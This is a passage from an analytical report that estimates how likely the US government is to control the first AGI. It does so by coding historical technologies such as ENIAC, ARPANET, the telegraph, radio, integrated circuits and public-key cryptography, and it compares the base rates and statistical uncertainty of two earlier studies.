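ENIAC's inventors, Eckert and Mauchly, left the university in March 1946 after a dispute over patent rights, four months before the Army accepted the machine, and started a company to build computers commercially. They filed for a patent on ENIAC in June 1947. Remington Rand, an office equipment company, bought their business in 1950 and delivered its first UNIVAC computer to the Census Bureau the following year. A federal court struck down the ENIAC patent in 1973, so nobody had exclusive rights to the basic invention.

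The Army had bought one machine, ENIAC, but not the people or knowledge behind it, which could easily move elsewhere. Because of wartime pressure, the engineers had built ENIAC from conventional circuits and components, so a competitor who understood the design could buy similar parts. The Ordnance Corps credited ENIAC with starting "a new multi-billion dollar industry." Private firms soon dominated that industry, although the government remained an important customer.

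DuPont's decision to give up its patents was unusual, and a modern contract would probably look more like ENIAC's. Under current law, a contractor can generally patent what it invents with federal money, while the government keeps a permanent license to use the invention for its own purposes. The government's rights to technical data depend on who paid for the development. It can use and disclose the data without restriction if it paid for everything, but can generally use the data only internally if the contractor did. An AI company that had already spent billions of its own dollars would have a strong position when negotiating such a contract.

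ENIAC passes the build-and-acquire rule as a private contractor project, because a single private university did the work under a contract it had accepted voluntarily. The result under the half-of-decisions rule is less certain. University engineers made nearly all the design choices, but officials decided whether to fund and continue the project, how much to risk on new technology, and where the machine would go. ENIAC passes if the officials' decisions get the most weight. The Pivotal study's code of 0.33 covers the digital electronic computer as a whole, so it does not establish whether ENIAC alone passes.

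### The ARPANET

The idea for the ARPANET came from a small circle of researchers who moved between universities, contractors and the Defense Department. One of them, J. C. R. Licklider, had worked for Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a Massachusetts research company, and then led computing research at the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In 1963 he wrote memoranda about a network on which computer users anywhere could communicate. He convinced his successors at ARPA, Ivan Sutherland and Bob Taylor, that the network was worth building.

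ARPA began funding the network in 1966, according to the encyclopedia entry *ARPANET*. In late 1968 it awarded BBN a contract to build the central piece of equipment, four small computers called Interface Message Processors. *History of Computer Communications* documents the contract with ARPA's original request and BBN's winning bid. The computers were packet switches, which passed data along in short blocks that could each take its own route. *Looking Back at the ARPANET Effort Decades Later* explains that leased long-distance telephone circuits connected the switches to each other, and that each switch was wired to the computers of the institution that housed it.

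BBN's employees built the switches, telephone companies owned the lines, and researchers at universities and other institutions ran the computers at each end. ARPA held the project together by paying for the network and choosing the contractors. Hauben argues in *Behind the Net* that the way ARPA supported and managed its contractors was crucial to the network's success. The Pivotal study estimates that a project taking the same share of today's economy would cost around $675 million, which is large but well below the cost of the Manhattan Project.

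The Defense Department had the power to shut down the ARPANET, and it did so in 1990. One of its agencies, the Defense Communications Agency, had taken over operation of the network in 1975. By 1990, a civilian agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), had built a faster network for universities, called NSFNET. Its backbone, the set of main long-distance links, carried traffic between smaller regional networks.

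The NSF also relied on outside organizations to run the backbone. Merit Network, a nonprofit, had managed it since 1987 in partnership with IBM and the telephone company MCI, according to a notice that MacLennan forwarded to a mailing list (*GONE*, 1995). In 1990 the partners set up another nonprofit to do some of the work. Private organizations therefore knew how to operate the network years before the government left.

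The NSF's exit took about three years. Merit Network's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019) describes how the NSF published a draft plan for comment in 1992, invited bids in May 1993 and made awards early in 1994. Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore (representing two regional telephone companies) won the contracts for the points where commercial networks would exchange traffic. MCI won a separate contract for a new high-speed research network. Merit kept the old backbone running until the new arrangements were ready, and the NSF shut it down at midnight on April 30, 1995.

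The NSF says the rapid growth of commercial Internet service prompted it to shut the network down. The agency had wanted a network for researchers, and once researchers could buy the same service from a company, it had little reason to keep paying for a public one.

Some public control lasted longer. In 1998 the NSF transferred the traffic exchange points to the commercial sector, and *NSF Shapes the Internet's Evolution* gives that year as the end of the agency's direct role. The Commerce Department, meanwhile, made an agreement with a nonprofit, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to oversee domain name registration. The department continued to supervise that system until 2016.

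The ARPANET passes both tests. ARPA decided to build it, chose the builders, and could stop funding it at any time, and a military agency later ran the finished network. "The Internet" in 1995 would be much harder to code, because by then the government was one participant among many and could switch off only its own part. The IAPS study classes the ARPANET as a consortium, which fits the network as a whole. Someone who considered the packet switch to be the invention could instead call it a private contractor project, because BBN built the switches.

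### Why control of the bomb lasted

Both tests cover the period when a technology is developed and first deployed, so ENIAC and the bomb get the same code. This hides a large difference that matters for the decades after the first AGI. The Army kept ENIAC, but private companies were soon building other electronic computers without needing the Army's permission, whereas the government has never given up control of the bomb.

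Physical bottlenecks explain part of this. A 2024 RAND report compared the governance of nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that physical and non-physical assets are difficult to govern in different ways. Making a nuclear bomb required uranium ore and factories that cost roughly 3,000 times as much as ENIAC. A government can monitor both the ore and the factories, but employees can memorize a computer design or network protocol and take that knowledge elsewhere.

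Commercial demand also mattered. Businesses wanted computers and network connections, and letting companies sell them meant the government could buy better ones. There was no prospect of a commercial market in atomic bombs. When Congress opened part of nuclear technology to companies in 1954, it opened power generation, which had ordinary customers.

### How government projects were organized

Private organizations did much of the work in all three cases, which suggests that "government project" is a loose description. The Pivotal and IAPS studies both estimated how common the different arrangements were, and their results seem at first to conflict.

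The Pivotal study examined who brought each government-controlled innovation to its final form. By its count, government employees finished the equivalent of 6.04 innovations and contractors finished 1.67, or 22% of the 7.71 total.

This figure is easy to confuse with the study's other 22%, which is the share of all 27.5 listed innovations that government employees completed (6.04). The contractors' share of all 27.5 is only 6%.

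The IAPS study instead sorted its government-led projects by form and found that consortia and private contracts, such as those for Lockheed Martin's fighter jets, were the most common. None was a nationalization. At first glance, the IAPS study seems to show that the government usually relied on outsiders, while the other study seems to show that it usually did the work itself.

Both descriptions can be true because the studies use different criteria. The Pivotal study sorted people by whom they mainly worked for at the end of a project. The IAPS categories depend on how many laboratories took part throughout the project and who owned them. If a government laboratory completes an invention with help from two companies, the IAPS study classifies the project as a consortium, while the Pivotal study classifies the work as completed by the government itself.

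The Manhattan Project shows how much this matters, because the IAPS study classifies it as a consortium and the Pivotal study classifies it as the work of government employees. Suppose a list of ten government projects contains five consortia, three private contracts and two government laboratories. Consortia and contracts make up 80% of the list. But if a coder treats everyone in the consortia as government staff, as the Pivotal study does with the Manhattan Project, then contractors completed only the three contract projects, or 30%.

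The IAPS study also covered more kinds of technology than the Pivotal study, adding very expensive projects and past AI systems. Expensive projects often need several organizations, so including them probably raised the share of consortia, though the difference in definitions would have produced much of the gap on its own.

The Pivotal figure depends heavily on a few quick judgments, as its author acknowledged. It is not clear that the bomb's builders were government employees any more than ENIAC's were. The University of California ran Los Alamos under an Army contract and paid its scientists, much as the University of Pennsylvania paid Eckert. If the bomb counts as one full case, moving it to the contractor column raises the contractors' share from 22% to 35% (2.67 / 7.71).

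This affects how to interpret the 22%. According to the Pivotal paper, the government has more control over a technology its own staff finish, because nobody else can immediately produce it. By this count, the government was the only party able to do so in most cases. The bomb fits this pattern poorly, because Groves needed DuPont for plutonium and nobody in the Army could have taken over DuPont's job at short notice. A government can have full legal authority over a project and still depend on a company that could refuse to continue.

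The military was in charge of all three projects by the time they succeeded, and this was typical. In the IAPS study, the military or an intelligence agency was in charge of 77% of government-led projects, based on a simple average across the five reference classes. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission and the NSF became involved once the technologies worked.

The absence of nationalization is harder to interpret, because an uncommon event can easily be missing from a short list. If the list had 15 government-led projects and each had a 10% chance of being a nationalization, the chance of seeing none would still be 0.9^15, or about 21%.

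There was also little to nationalize. When Roosevelt committed to building the bomb, no American company had a bomb project that the Army could seize, and the same was true of ENIAC and the ARPANET. The government started early enough to hire the people it needed. If it started after private companies had built the laboratories and hired most of the experts, it would have to decide whether to nationalize those companies, which it did not have to do in any of these three cases.

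## Technologies that private firms kept or got back

The atomic bomb, ENIAC and the ARPANET began as government projects. The American or British government was also involved, sometimes heavily, in the early history of the telegraph, radio, the integrated circuit and public-key cryptography, but all four ended up mostly outside government control. Because these four cases share an outcome, we can't use them to estimate how often governments lose or decline a technology, but they can help explain why it happens and show two easy mistakes in counting such cases.

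### The telegraph

Samuel Morse hoped that Congress would buy the rights to his telegraph and that the Post Office would run the network. In 1837 the Treasury secretary asked for advice on setting up a national "system of telegraphs." Seventeen of the 18 replies assumed an optical system, which relayed visual signals between stations, and only Morse proposed an electric one. He received a patent in 1840.

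According to Invention & Technology's *The Selling of Samuel Morse*, a federal purchase of Morse's telegraph had the support of his main backers, the head of the Patent Office, several influential newspapers and Henry Clay, the Whig candidate for president in 1844. Congress was also one of the few possible buyers, because venture capital was scarce in the United States. In Britain, investors paid £115,000 in 1845 for a large stake in a rival electric telegraph.

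Congress appropriated $30,000 for a trial of Morse's telegraph on March 3, 1843, according to the timeline in the Library of Congress's *Samuel F. B. Morse Papers*, although USPS's *Telegraph* (2008) dates the appropriation to 1842. Morse built a 40-mile line between Washington and Baltimore and sent his first message, "What hath God wrought," on May 24, 1844. In March 1845 Congress put the line under the postmaster general, and Morse became a Post Office employee. The line opened to the public on April 1. A Senate history, *May 24, 1844*, says the Post Office took over the line and began charging fees earlier, in October 1844.

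Few people used the line, even at low prices. Washington and Baltimore were close together and already had excellent mail service. Morse expected an extension to New York to do better, but Congress refused to fund it, first in June 1844 and again in February 1845. At the end of 1845 he offered the telegraph to the government for $100,000. Postmaster General Cave Johnson replied that he doubted the line could cover its costs whatever it charged, and the government declined.

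USPS's *What hath God wrought?* describes how Johnson went from fierce skeptic of the telegraph to supporter. He called it "vastly superior" to any other means of spreading information and urged the government to keep control of it, but Congress was more concerned about the telegraph's losses.

Private companies were already building telegraph lines. In May 1845 Amos Kendall, a former postmaster general, helped found the Magnetic Telegraph Company to extend the government's line to Philadelphia and New York. Morse and his associates, and later the company, ran the government's line at their own expense and kept any profits. Johnson sold the line in March 1847. By 1850 twenty companies operated an estimated 12,000 miles of telegraph lines.

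An 1866 law gave the government a second chance to own the telegraph. The law, quoted in U.S. Reports, the official record of Supreme Court decisions, offered telegraph companies certain privileges. In exchange, the United States could buy all the lines of any company that accepted, at an appraised value, at any time after the first five years. Western Union became the dominant telegraph company that year, so the government could have bought much of the national network from a single seller. It never did, and the network stayed private except for a short period during the First World War.

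The coding of the telegraph depends on which stage is counted. Two British promoters, Charles Wheatstone and William Cooke, had installed electric telegraphs on several railroads before Morse finished his line, so a coder looking for the first working system anywhere would record no US government control. Morse had also built a working device before Congress gave him any money. But Congress decided whether to build the first public line in the United States, the government owned it, and the Post Office decided how to use it. That line therefore passes the build-and-acquire rule, and it also passes the half-of-decisions rule if the decisions about funding and use outweigh Morse's technical choices. The national network that followed fails both rules.

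The telegraph does not affect the base rate in *Will the US Government Control the First AGI*, because that study's list starts in 1886. But it complicates one explanation for private control. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney suggest that technologies with many uses are less likely to come from government projects because private firms can make money from them. Yet Congress gave up the telegraph because it did not expect the telegraph to make money, while investors correctly expected that it would.

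### Radio

The Navy took over radio during the First World War and tried to keep it. A 1912 law let the president close radio stations or have the government use them in wartime, provided the owners received fair compensation. President Wilson relied on that law in *Executive Order No. 2585* (US State Department, 1917), issued on April 6, the day the United States entered the war. The Navy took control of the stations the next day.

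Some officials had wanted a permanent takeover before the war. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes a 1916 bill that would have let government stations compete for commercial business and let the Navy buy coastal stations from willing sellers. That December, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and license no new ones. He wanted to end interference between stations, duplicated work and poor discipline on the air. American Marconi, a British-controlled company and the only important radio operator left in the country, led the opposition. Congress was still holding hearings when the United States broke off relations with Germany, and the wartime takeover made the bill less urgent.

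Daniels used the war to buy radio stations and equipment before Congress had agreed to the purchases. The Navy bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and most of American Marconi's shore stations, and it persuaded the federal Shipping Board to buy the radio equipment on American merchant ships. According to the New York Herald (1918), the station purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111. American Marconi kept only its four high-power stations.

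In December 1918, Daniels returned to Congress and asked it to make the Navy's control permanent. The purchases had created opposition, and one congressman accused him of spending public money on stations after the committee had declined to approve the purchase. The Republicans, who favored private industry, had just won both houses in the midterm elections. On January 16, 1919, before the newly elected members took office, the House committee unanimously set the bill aside, with its Democrats voting against their own administration. Congress never took the bill up again. In July 1919, Wilson approved returning the stations to their owners on March 1, 1920.

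By then most Navy officials had stopped seeking public ownership. They had wanted it partly to keep Britain from dominating world communications, and a strong American company could do that too. General Electric had spent more than $1 million developing the Alexanderson alternator, a machine that could send radio signals across an ocean. British Marconi wanted exclusive use of it and had offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters.

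In April 1919 two naval officers, Admiral Bullard and Commander Hooper, met General Electric's directors in New York. According to Howeth, Bullard told the company that the president was interested and appealed to the directors' patriotism, and they voted to end the company's talks with Marconi. The officers had no order or law that forced General Electric to do so.

General Electric now had an expensive machine and no buyer. The officers suggested that the company start its own international radio service, and the two sides drafted an agreement. Under its terms, the Navy would urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly on long-distance radio, and a senior naval officer would attend its board meetings. But Daniels still preferred government ownership and was uneasy about creating a private monopoly. He said he had to consult colleagues in the cabinet and Congress first.

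General Electric went ahead without him, buying out British Marconi's stake in American Marconi and incorporating the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on October 17, 1919. The magazine Radio Broadcast also described General Electric as acting on its own initiative after the Navy's plan fell through, and reported that General Electric and Westinghouse interests supplied most of RCA's $25 million in capital.

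RCA kept some of the features the Navy wanted. Its directors had to be American citizens, foreigners could vote no more than 20% of its stock, and its board could let the government take part in running the company. The board invited Wilson to name a naval officer to present the government's views, and Bullard attended 29 of 32 meetings in that role. He may have had some influence, but he was there at the board's invitation. Within 30 months of General Electric's decision to go ahead alone, Owen Young, the General Electric executive who chaired RCA, said he knew of no executive department that could speak with authority on radio.

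RCA clearly fails both rules. The wartime network is harder to code, because the Navy made nearly all the decisions about how to use equipment that private companies had mostly developed. It fails the build-and-acquire rule, since the government became involved after the work was finished. Under the half-of-decisions rule, the result depends on whether the coder counts development and deployment decisions together. The alternator fails both rules, because General Electric had developed it and still owned it. The Navy kept the alternator from a foreign buyer but did not control it, so a coder who looked only at that sale could easily record government control by mistake.

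### How long the wartime takeovers lasted

Wilson also put the telegraph and telephone systems under the postmaster general during the war. Like the official in charge of radio, the postmaster general wanted to keep them, and he pleaded with Congress to leave the telegraph in government hands. USPS credits his department with improvements such as sending letters overnight by wire for postmen to deliver the next morning. But Congress returned the systems to private industry in July 1919. The Navy's control of radio ended in March 1920, less than 16 months after the armistice.

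The government had taken control of each of these systems under emergency powers, and their private owners wanted them back. Keeping control in peacetime would have required a new law, so opponents only had to stop Congress from passing one. The atomic bomb had no previous private owner who could ask for it back after the next war.

The government controlled the stations it bought for longer than the ones it seized. After March 1920 the Navy still owned most of the coastal stations, and ships and businesses needed them. So in June 1920 Congress allowed the Navy to carry private messages for two years in places without adequate commercial service. Congress extended that permission twice and made it permanent in 1927, though the Navy's service only supplemented a private industry.

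These takeovers are weak evidence about what would happen to AGI. They happened under one president in one war, and Congress ended them in the same political climate, so they are closer to one observation than three. A temporary takeover could also matter much more for AGI than it did for radio. The Navy held the radio stations for almost three years, and a government that held the first AGI for that long might make most of the decisions people care about before it had to give it back.

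### The transistor and the integrated circuit

Private companies invented the parts that modern computers are made of. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built the first transistor, an electronic switch and amplifier, in 1947. In 1958 Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an integrated circuit, which combines several components on one piece of semiconductor. The next year Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor invented a version that was easier to manufacture.

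The government mattered most as a customer. In 1962 NASA announced that the prototype guidance computer for its Apollo spacecraft would use Fairchild's circuits. The Apollo computer project needed 200,000 of them, according to the Computer History Museum. That fall Texas Instruments won a contract for 13 custom circuits for the guidance system of the Air Force's Minuteman II missile. NASA and the Air Force both took a considerable risk on a new product. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes an analysis that credits these two purchasing decisions with moving the technology into large-scale production.

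History of Computer Communications reproduces yearly sales figures from a book by the economist Richard Nelson. The column for other buyers is total purchases minus federal purchases.

| Year | Total shipments ($ million) | Federal government ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
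| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

Federal purchases grew every year, but the government's share fell because other buyers' purchases grew much faster, from almost nothing in 1962 to $197 million in 1968.

The figures for individual programs are less reliable. FedTech repeats a documentary's claim that NASA was buying 60% of American integrated circuits by the mid-1960s, but the Computer History Museum reports that Minuteman had overtaken Apollo as the largest single customer by 1965. The two claims are unlikely to both be true of 1965. The federal government accounted for 72% of sales by value that year, so if NASA had bought 60%, only 12% would have been left for all other agencies, including the Air Force, which ran Minuteman. The 60% figure might fit 1964 better.

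### Buying is not controlling

The early integrated circuit does not count as government-controlled, even though the government bought every one that companies sold in 1962, because neither test depends on who the customers were. NASA received chips but did not gain the right to tell Fairchild when to start or stop developing them, or who else could buy them.

The Apollo program chose its chip supplier as a customer. The Computer History Museum's *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* describes how Eldon Hall, who led the computer's hardware design at an MIT laboratory, was disappointed with Texas Instruments' progress and watched other manufacturers. Hall then had to persuade NASA to use integrated circuits at all. Companies had already invented them, so the integrated circuit fails both tests. The transistor also fails both, because AT&T's own laboratory developed it and AT&T decided what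 to do with it.

Brock's *An Existential Entrepreneur* gives the military a larger part. In his account, military planners decided during the Second World War that electronics were essential, then identified the obstacles, including size, weight, reliability, manufacturing cost and the difficulty of assembling complex circuits. The military worked on those problems continuously until the mid-1960s. If Brock is right, companies were inventing solutions to problems that the military had chosen and was ready to pay for. That is a good reason to doubt the industry would have developed as quickly without the government, but it doesn't mean officials made half of the important decisions at Texas Instruments or Fairchild.

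The custom Minuteman circuits are harder to classify. Texas Instruments developed them under contract for one missile, and the Air Force got the result. A coder who listed "the Minuteman II guidance circuits" as a technology could reasonably record a government-led project carried out by private contractors, but that description would not fit the integrated circuit in general. The integrated circuit is the better comparison for the first AGI, because the Minuteman circuits were a specialized version of something that already existed.

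A sole customer has power over its suppliers. If NASA and the Air Force had canceled their orders in 1963, the chip makers might have slowed down or abandoned the product. The Army had similar power over ENIAC, but it had also paid for the development and owned the machine. The government's power over the chip makers lasted only the few years in which they had nobody else to sell to.

A rule that counts a technology as government-controlled whenever the government buys at least half of the product would therefore give strange results. The integrated circuit would count as government-controlled through 1966 and as private from 1967, even though the same companies owned the technology and made the decisions throughout. The rule could also misclassify an AI company that earns most of its revenue from the Defense Department.

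### Public-key cryptography

People used to need a shared secret key before they could exchange coded messages, so someone had to deliver the key safely first. Public-key cryptography removes that need by using two keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it. This lets strangers communicate securely, which is why the technique became so important for online commerce.

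Mathematicians at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption in secret. James Ellis set out the idea in a 1970 internal report. Clifford Cocks described a working method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson added another in reports from 1974 and 1976. According to O'Reilly, which published a textbook covering this history, one of Cocks's systems was a variant of what later became publicly known as RSA, a widely used form of public-key encryption.

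Academics in the United States made the same discoveries without knowing about the British work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea from Stanford in 1976, and Ralph Merkle had been working on similar ideas at Berkeley. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA at MIT in 1977. GCHQ did not make its claim public until December 1997, when it began putting old papers online. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that the British had made a parallel discovery.

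GCHQ seems to have gained little from its head start. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that people whose job was to protect a military did not see the problems that mattered to businesses and private citizens. He says the British never thought of digital signatures, which let a reader check who sent a message, and did not see their discovery as a tool for key management. He may be too hard on them about key management, because Ellis later wrote that he had started from the same motivation as Diffie and Hellman. Either way, the academics published their work, so other people could build on it.

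The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption. For much of the 1990s it restricted exports of encryption software under rules meant for weapons, and in 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government obtain the keys. The chip had few buyers, and the government relaxed most of the export rules in 2000. By then the methods had been in print for more than 20 years, and programmers anywhere could write their own versions.

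The US government did not control the first public-key system under either rule. The British government would pass both tests for GCHQ's version, since it employed the inventors, could stop their work, and kept the result. Counting US allies as well as the US government, as Anderson-Samways's original data did, would therefore change this case's code from no control to control. The version that spread came from universities and fails both tests.

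### Secret inventions and the count

Before December 1997, anyone recording who invented public-key cryptography would have credited the American universities, because GCHQ had kept Cocks's discovery secret for 24 years. Even after the disclosure, Schneier pointed out, nobody outside the agencies knew whether the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had found the technique before hearing about it from the British. If it had, the US government would have been first.

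Errors like this probably make government control look rarer than it was. A company usually has to sell or patent an invention to profit from it, and academics build careers on publishing, but an intelligence agency can use an invention in secret for decades.

Secrecy can distort a list in two ways. A technology may be on the list with the wrong inventor, or it may be missing altogether. The Pivotal study counts 7.71 government-controlled innovations out of 27.5. If *m* entries with a code of 0 should have a 1, and another *k* government inventions are missing, then the corrected rate is:

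(7.71 + *m* + *k*) / (27.5 + *k*)

With no errors the rate is 28%. One wrongly credited invention would raise it to 31.7%, one missing invention to 30.6%, and three missing inventions to 35.1%. Nobody knows the true values of *m* and *k*, so the formula can't be used to correct the rate, but it shows roughly how many undiscovered cases it would take to change the result much.

There are two reasons not to add many imaginary secret projects to the list. A project with factories and thousands of workers is much harder to hide for decades than an idea known to a few mathematicians. The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from the public only until the United States used the bomb. A secret invention may also never become important enough to belong on the list. GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography changed very little outside GCHQ, and the technology is important mainly because of the academics'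 version.

The last argument works less well for AGI. Most of the value of public-key cryptography came from widespread use, but an agency or company that built an AGI in secret could benefit from it right away. The AGI could therefore matter a great deal before the public knew it existed.

Undiscovered government inventions are most likely among recent technologies. If another agency kept its discoveries secret for as long as GCHQ did, those made after 2002 would still be unknown at the end of 2026. The Pivotal study's list runs to 2023, so future disclosures are most likely to change the codes of its newest entries.

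## Counting the cases

In the Pivotal study, the US government controlled 28% of the listed innovations. The IAPS study has five rates, from 23% to 78%. Both studies draw on Anderson-Samways's research and share many cases, so it is odd that their results differ so much. The gap probably comes more from how they handled foreign inventions than from any disagreement about history.

### The Pivotal study's list

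The Pivotal author adapted Anderson-Samways's list, which has 27.5 innovations, dated from 1886 to 2023, in three categories:

- **General-purpose technologies**, which have many uses across the economy and much room for improvement, such as the computer.
- **Ambitious technologies** that a serious field of science or engineering deliberately tried to develop, and did.
- **Key dual-use technologies**, which have both beneficial and harmful uses, often civilian and military.

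The Pivotal author also kept almost all of Anderson-Samways's codes for who controlled each innovation. The list includes both famous inventions, such as the automobile, and specialized ones, such as the first synthetic bacterial genome (2010), which is coded 0.

The codes add up to 7.71 across 27.5 cases, so the base rate is 28%. The number of cases isn't whole because at least one entry counts as only part of a case.

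Every technology on the list worked, so the 28% is a share of successful inventions. Applying it to AGI assumes that somebody eventually builds one. Failed projects don't belong in this calculation, though leaving them out would be a serious flaw in an estimate of how often government research projects succeed.

### The IAPS study's five classes

For *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney started from five lists made by others. They removed technologies not developed solely in the United States and applied the build-and-acquire rule to the rest, which left 35 innovations.

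The general-purpose technologies come from a 2005 book by the economists Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar. To qualify, a technology must start with much room for improvement and eventually become widely used, with many uses and many side effects on the rest of the economy. The book lists 24, beginning with the domestication of plants. Anderson-Samways and Delaney dropped every technology that predates the Industrial Revolution, along with nine later ones, including railways, electricity and the automobile. That leaves five: the airplane, mass production, the computer, the Internet and biotechnology. The class's 40% rate is therefore two of the five, presumably the computer and the Internet.

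The list of ambitious science and engineering goals comes from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), which estimated when AGI would arrive. To gauge how hard such goals usually are, Davidson considered technologies that were ambitious but feasible and that a serious technical field was explicitly trying to build. Using this and other classes, he judged that a new field's chance of reaching a goal like AGI in its first year was between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Anderson-Samways and Delaney reused the list to study who had led the projects. They dropped seven entries, including the steam engine, antibiotics and the gene-editing method CRISPR, and found that governments had led 63% of the rest.

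They took their list of dual-use technologies, meaning developments with both beneficial and harmful applications or consequences, from a 2014 review of Canadian research policy by Williams-Jones, Olivier and Smith. They again removed seven entries, including chlorine gas, the Human Genome Project, and research on the range of hosts that H5N1 bird flu can infect. The government led 57% of the rest.

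The megaprojects come from a database of project costs by Brian Potter. A project had to cost more than 0.1% of US GDP in the years it ran. The Apollo program qualifies because it cost about $2 billion a year when GDP was around $800 billion, or roughly 0.25%. The Boeing 747 falls short, since its development cost about $760 million over three years, or about 0.025% of GDP a year. The government-led share of this class is 78%.

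The past AI systems come from a dataset of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research group. Anderson-Samways and Delaney included a model if it was developed in the United States, had more than 1,000 citations, and was marked by Epoch as historically significant. Of the models they included, 23% were government-led.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney had reasons to expect some of these differences. They noted that profits draw private firms to general-purpose technologies, that the uncertain payoff from an ambitious technical goal deters such firms, and that few can afford a megaproject. They thought dual-use technologies could push the estimate either way, because these interest both the government and private firms. They included past AI systems because private firms' lead in the field may be self-perpetuating.

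The study gives percentages rather than the number of cases in each class, but each percentage implies a minimum class size. For example, a class needs at least 13 cases to produce 23%.

| Class | Government-led share | Smallest count that gives this share |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | 2 of 5 |
| Ambitious science and engineering goals | 63% | 5 of 8 |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | 4 of 7 |
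| Megaprojects | 78% | 7 of 9 |
| Past AI systems | 23% | 3 of 13 |

### Foreign inventions in the denominator

Suppose a list has ten inventions, six American and four foreign. The US government controlled three of the American ones and none of the foreign ones.

- Counting all ten inventions, as the Pivotal study would, the rate is 3 / 10 = 30%.
- Counting only the American ones, as the IAPS study would, the rate is 3 / 6 = 50%.

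Both rates come from the same history. The US government controlled 30% of all the important inventions on the list and 50% of the American ones. The first rate is the second multiplied by the American share of the list (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

This effect is large in the real data. At least five of the entries that Anderson-Samways and Delaney removed as foreign or international are on the Pivotal list. They are the automobile, nanotechnology, the human genome, the Standard Model of particle physics, and a project that used protein design to extend a virus's host range. If all five are coded 0, removing them raises the Pivotal rate from 28% to 34% (7.71 / 22.5).

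The Pivotal list may include more of the innovations that the IAPS study excluded. Eight others would fit the Pivotal study's categories and period: lean production, the structure of DNA, DNA sequencing, antibiotics, chlorine gas and sulfur mustard (dated from their use in the First World War), and the mousepox and H5N1 experiments. If all eight are on the list with a code of 0, removing them as well would leave 14.5 American innovations and a rate of 7.71 / 14.5, or 53%.

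That is within the 40% to 63% range that the IAPS study found for the same three kinds of technology. Foreign inventions could therefore explain nearly all the gap between the Pivotal rate and the three IAPS rates. The two extreme figures, 23% and 78%, are for kinds of technology that the Pivotal study did not treat as categories.

The choice of denominator matters most to someone who expects the United States to build AGI first. The 28% calculated above includes the historical share of inventions that were American, 14.5 / 27.5, or 53%, which is the same as the rate for American inventions. A forecaster who puts the chance of an American first at 90% would replace that share with 0.9 and get 0.9 × 0.53, or about 48%, instead of 28%. The exact result depends on the guess about the eight extra entries, but a rate for American inventions is easier to use because the forecaster can combine it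 with a current estimate of where AGI will be built.

### Other reasons the rates differ

The studies also test control differently. Neither test is stricter in every case, so it is hard to say which gives higher rates overall. The build-and-acquire rule fairly clearly gives the computer a higher score, since ENIAC passes it outright, while the Pivotal study codes the computer as 0.33. Changing that code to 1 would raise the Pivotal rate from 28% to 30.5%, a small change compared with the effect of foreign inventions.

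The IAPS study's classes also overlap. Their smallest possible sizes add up to 5 + 8 + 7 + 9 + 13 = 42, but there are only 35 innovations, so some must appear in more than one class. If any class is larger than its minimum, the overlap is greater.

The five rates are therefore not five separate pieces of evidence. The atomic bomb, for example, could reasonably be classed as an ambitious goal, a dual-use technology and a megaproject. If it is in all three classes, and each class is as small as its rate allows, recoding the bomb from government-led to private would lower their rates from 63% to 50%, from 57% to 43%, and from 78% to 67%. Treating the three high rates as separate confirmations may therefore mean counting the Manhattan Project three times. The overlap also matters when forecasters combine the classes into one probability.

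### How uncertain the 28% is

With so few cases, the 28% could be some way off even if every case is coded correctly. To estimate how far off, we can assume the US government controls important inventions at some underlying rate, and treat the 27.5 cases as independent draws, like tosses of a weighted coin. We can then work out which underlying rates could plausibly have produced a result of 28%.

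The Wilson interval does this, and it works better with small samples than the usual "plus or minus" formula. It includes every underlying rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, which corresponds to 95% confidence. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, the formulas are:

Center = (*p* + *z*² / 2*n*) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

Half-width = *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n* + *z*² / 4*n*²) / (1 + *z*² / *n*)

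For the Pivotal study, *p* = 0.28 and *n* = 27.5:

1. *z*² / *n* = 3.8416 / 27.5 = 0.1397, so both formulas have a denominator of 1.1397.
2. The center is (0.28 + 0.0698) / 1.1397 = 0.307.
3. The square root is √(0.00733 + 0.00127) = 0.0927.
4. The half-width is 1.96 × 0.0927 / 1.1397 = 0.1595.
5. The interval runs from 0.307 − 0.1595 to 0.307 + 0.1595, or roughly 15% to 47%.

The interval's center is a little above 28% because the method shifts estimates from small samples toward 50%. The interval includes values from about one in seven to nearly half, so the data can't distinguish between a rate of 20% and one of 40%. They are evidence against the view that the government nearly always controls important inventions, or almost never does.

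The real uncertainty is larger because the cases are not independent. Several came from the same wars, agencies and budgets, so they provide less information than the same number of independent cases would. If the 27.5 cases contain only as much information as 15 independent ones, which is just a guess, the interval widens to between 12% and 53%.

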